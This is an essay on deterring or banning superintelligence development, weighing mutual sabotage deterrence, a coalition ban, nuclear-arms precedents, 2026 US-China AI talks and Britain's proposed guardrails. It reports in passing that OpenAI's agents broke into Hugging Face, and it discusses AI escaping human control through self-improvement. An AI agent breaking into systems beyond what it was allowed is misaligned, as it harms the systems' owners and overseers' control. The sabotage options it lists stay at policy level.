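| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

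The evidence offered for the first step is a case from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state can fear a rival's project, have the means to damage it, and still decide that an attack is too risky.

Sabotage is also a milder threat than nuclear retaliation, because a state that loses a data centre still exists. Suppose a successful bid is worth G to a state, sabotage would cost it L, and rivals would stop the bid in time with probability s. The state is better off not trying if

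s > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would lose as much from sabotage of its AI project as it would gain from winning the race, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If it would lose only a tenth as much, rivals have to succeed 91% of the time. To succeed, they have to notice the project, decide to act and carry out the attack. With an 80% chance at each stage, they would succeed only 51% of the time.

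### What would count as a bid

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Under nuclear deterrence, states mainly threatened to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to respond to research. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about projects that attempt fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI helps people. In 2026 the leading companies were moving gradually from AI-assisted research to autonomous research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's records, could estimate AI's contribution only within a wide range, and a foreign government would usually know less.

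A rival that waits for proof that another state has fully automated its AI research may act too late. Acting earlier, on partial automation, would mean attacking companies that also sell chatbots and coding tools to millions of people. A state could exploit this by automating its research in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should explain their escalation ladders in advance. A rival would then know how the other side might respond, but not which projects would provoke a response. Their better answer is inspection. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to a rival's data centres, and then spare the ones that only serve customers. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually examine code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets. But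 both sides would first have to agree on what was forbidden and trust the inspecting AI, and by then they would have something close to a treaty.

OpenAI has publicly set a date for an automated AI researcher, which is about as open a statement of its plans as a rival could expect. As far as the public record shows, China has responded to American AI development with talks and with protests about chip controls. It may not see OpenAI's plan as a bid for dominance, or it may be acting in secret. Either way, there is little public evidence that the deterrent already works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

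### Hidden and dispersed projects

China can probably see much of what American AI projects are doing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Deterrence is mutual only if both countries can see into each other's laboratories, and neither claim shows that the United States can see into Chinese ones equally well.

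Security that protects a model from thieves also makes the project harder for rival states to watch or sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such security to keep weights away from terrorists. But if American laboratories also shut out Chinese spies, China would have less warning of a bid for dominance and might assume the worst.

A state could also hide the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction or recruit someone inside it. This is a good answer for a single bunker, but not for a project spread over many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, yet the one public test described earlier missed every site below ten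 megawatts. Distributed training and better algorithms would make small sites more useful.

### Too little warning

If AI speeds up its own development, rivals have less time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of automated research that moves ten times as fast as today's. At that speed, a country with a seven-month lead could make another seven months' progress in three weeks. In that time, its rival's spies would have to notice the change, convince their leaders and prepare an attack.

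Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act well before a project nears completion, while the project still depends on a large building and a power supply. But the earlier a state acts, the weaker its evidence that the project is dangerous. Attacking on suspicion would gain it time but also hit more harmless projects.

An attack also destroys less than it seems to. Chips and cooling systems are hard to replace, but a developer can keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere. Once it has enough chips again, it can continue where it stopped. Rivals would therefore have to repeat their attacks for as long as the danger lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that sabotage mainly postpones superintelligence, and they don't intend the stand-off to last for decades. They want states to use the time to set up inspections.

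### Sabotage and war

The mildest attacks are the least likely to start a war, but they are also poor deterrents. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer whose run was sabotaged by a hacker may blame bad luck and try again. If the attacker reveals the sabotage, the developer can fix the flaw that made it possible. Tampering with a model might also make it more dangerous, for example by damaging its safety training while leaving its abilities intact.

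The victim may also blame the wrong country. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them when he spoke, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). After an unexplained failure at a large AI data centre, a government that expected sabotage might retaliate against an innocent rival.

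Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. States could develop better cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They could also agree not to fortify the data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew, but it took long negotiations. Each side could also watch for large defensive sites by satellite, whereas it is much harder to confirm that a rival has left its computers open to attack.

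MAIM is most convincing against a government that puts most of its chips into one huge, openly announced project. In late 2026, several companies were instead automating their research gradually, in data centres that also served customers. The threat of sabotage could still discourage one country from suddenly sprinting ahead, but it offers little protection if both countries approach superintelligence at about the same speed.

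### Agreement from shared fear

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to hold back out of fear of the technology itself, even if no rival threatens them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because finishing first is worth nothing if whoever builds superintelligence dies along with everyone else. Such a government would want to join a treaty and help enforce it.

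The argument also applies to a leader who isn't convinced of the danger. Suppose the governments of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence. They could announce that they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their lives, and that they would use military force if diplomacy failed. Even a leader who thought they were wrong would probably not want to challenge them.

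This coalition would have a clearer red line than MAIM, because it would forbid every attempt, whoever made it. It would still need to define an attempt, for example as a training run above an agreed size. The coalition would also be stronger than a single rival, and a target would find it harder to dismiss its warnings as an excuse to hold back a competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They consider a voluntary halt hopeless without verification and the threat of force. The coalition would have both, so their objection applies mainly to getting the great powers to join.

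Whether rival states would keep to a limit depends on how strongly their leaders believe in the danger. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* suggests that people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who thinks it has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. That leader would cheat unless he thought extinction was more than 19 times as bad as victory was good. If the odds were reversed, he would hold back even if he thought extinction was only a tenth as bad as victory was good.

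Fear of extinction could make rivals easier to deter, and a limit easier to enforce, even if governments don't agree that superintelligence means certain death. Suppose a leader puts the risk of extinction at 5% and considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good. If a certain victory is worth 1 to him, an unopposed bid is worth 0.45 (0.95 − 10 × 0.05). If he values being sabotaged at −1, then by the formula above a 31% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter him, compared with 50% if he saw no risk of extinction.

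The coalition's threat is much less credible against its own strongest members. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the others would have to attack a nuclear power or let it continue. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that saving humanity would justify even a war, which is true if superintelligence is as deadly as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But governments less sure of the danger would hesitate, and the country that broke the agreement might count on that.

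The same piece cites the American strike of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for using force. The strike did not end the dispute, and in November 2026 Trump was still telling Xi Jinping, China's president, that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

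### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for supply. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and advanced AI needs chips that even fewer can make. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by licensing each sale, recording each transfer and checking that chips stay at the locations their owners declared.

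Limiting AI is only partly similar to limiting nuclear weapons. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours, which is impossible with uranium. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI ability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

Civilian use is also harder to separate from dangerous use with AI than with nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Inspectors can't tell by measuring a chip whether it will be used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. Businesses use AI more widely than they have used nuclear technology, so strict limits would meet more opposition.

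*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* points out that the world has gone more than eighty years without a large nuclear war, and suggests that a delay that long might be enough for AI. But over that time, the number of countries with nuclear weapons rose from one to nine. The world survived this spread because owning a bomb doesn't kill anyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first country to build a superintelligence would kill everyone, so a ban could not fail even once. They cite North Korea as a government that broke international law to get the bomb but has never used it, because its leaders don't want to die. The same case shows that a poor and isolated state can build a forbidden weapon despite opposition from every great power.

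### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

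The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also working on its own bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps would cause similar trouble today. A freeze at present levels would leave the United States several months ahead, and China would have to trust it not to use that advantage. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, raises a similar objection to three-way nuclear talks, arguing that they would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A lead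 of a few months in AI is easier to overcome than a monopoly on the bomb, so the two countries might still agree on terms.

MIRI's draft treaty gives both the United States and China a veto, even over inspections of their own territory. This avoids the dispute over the veto that Baruch's plan ran into. Baruch wanted an authority that could punish a great power, and the Soviet Union would not join it.

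Later agreements were less ambitious. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect most of the banned tests with its own instruments. A first AI agreement could likewise limit only the largest data centres, which satellites can find, and leave the harder cases for later.

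### The US-China talks

The United States and China had agreed on a communications link for AI by late 2026, but not on a limit. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, a White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next meeting was due by November. The two countries would also create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

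Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a prepared speech on 10 November. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The table lists the documents separately from the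 spoken claims.

| Date in 2026 | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet |
| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models | Speech by Bessent |
| 19 November | AI should always remain under human control | Xi's remarks, as reported by Chinese state media |
| 19 November | A nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Joint declaration by China, Russia and the United States |
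| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump at a news conference |
| 20 November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent on television |

The joint declaration, which also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, shows that the leaders could put a shared danger in writing when they wanted to. They produced nothing comparable on AI, and even the September fact sheet was one government's account of the results.

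The incident channel could still be useful, especially if states expect sabotage. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation. But the channel depends on the sender telling the truth, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other is building.

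### What the two governments have said about slowing down

Neither government has agreed to slow down. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and when he later talked about joint guardrails, he did not include a limit on development. At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people have to watch, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence. The remark suggests that he is still thinking mainly about winning.

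Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for China and the United States to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the US Commerce Department's decision, three days before the meeting, to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If Chinese leaders share his view, they may treat an American proposal for a limit as another chip restriction.

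According to jacquesthibs, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers think it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

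An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), was more explicit about that. Zhong Yan (2026) treated loss of control as a real risk but rejected refusing to develop AI. The commentary blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on America's market-led approach, which it described as paying too little attention to safety. On that view, better US rules would solve much of the problem, and China would have less reason to stop.

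Chinese officials also fear that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency, warned of this in September, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). This fear could make the government willing to restrict AI at home. But a state that fears political unrest needs obedient AI, and could decide that a more capable system would help it keep order.

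Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improvement. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If Chinese officials think the same way, they may fear accidents and unemployment but lack the belief a coalition would need, that a finished superintelligence would endanger its owner.

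Wang, who co-created MAIM, has also become more worried about that danger. On 22 November he warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He urged the industry to leave its "default path", but he still runs AI at one of the companies following it.

### Britain's proposal

Burnham went further than either Trump or Xi on 30 November. He said that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that countries had to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain's AI Security Institute supported his warning in a letter. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they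 would work on more powerful systems.

The British government published his proposal in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It asks countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
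- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. The AI Security Institute planned to publish draft international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help with verification, since the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

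But the four guardrails contain no limit on computing power, no waiting period and no penalty for a country that ignores them. A government could accept all four and keep building more capable AI as fast as possible. Independent checks would help a later agreement most, because inspectors who had already worked inside the laboratories would know better what to look for. The compact is due almost a year after Burnham's warning. A month before that warning, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.
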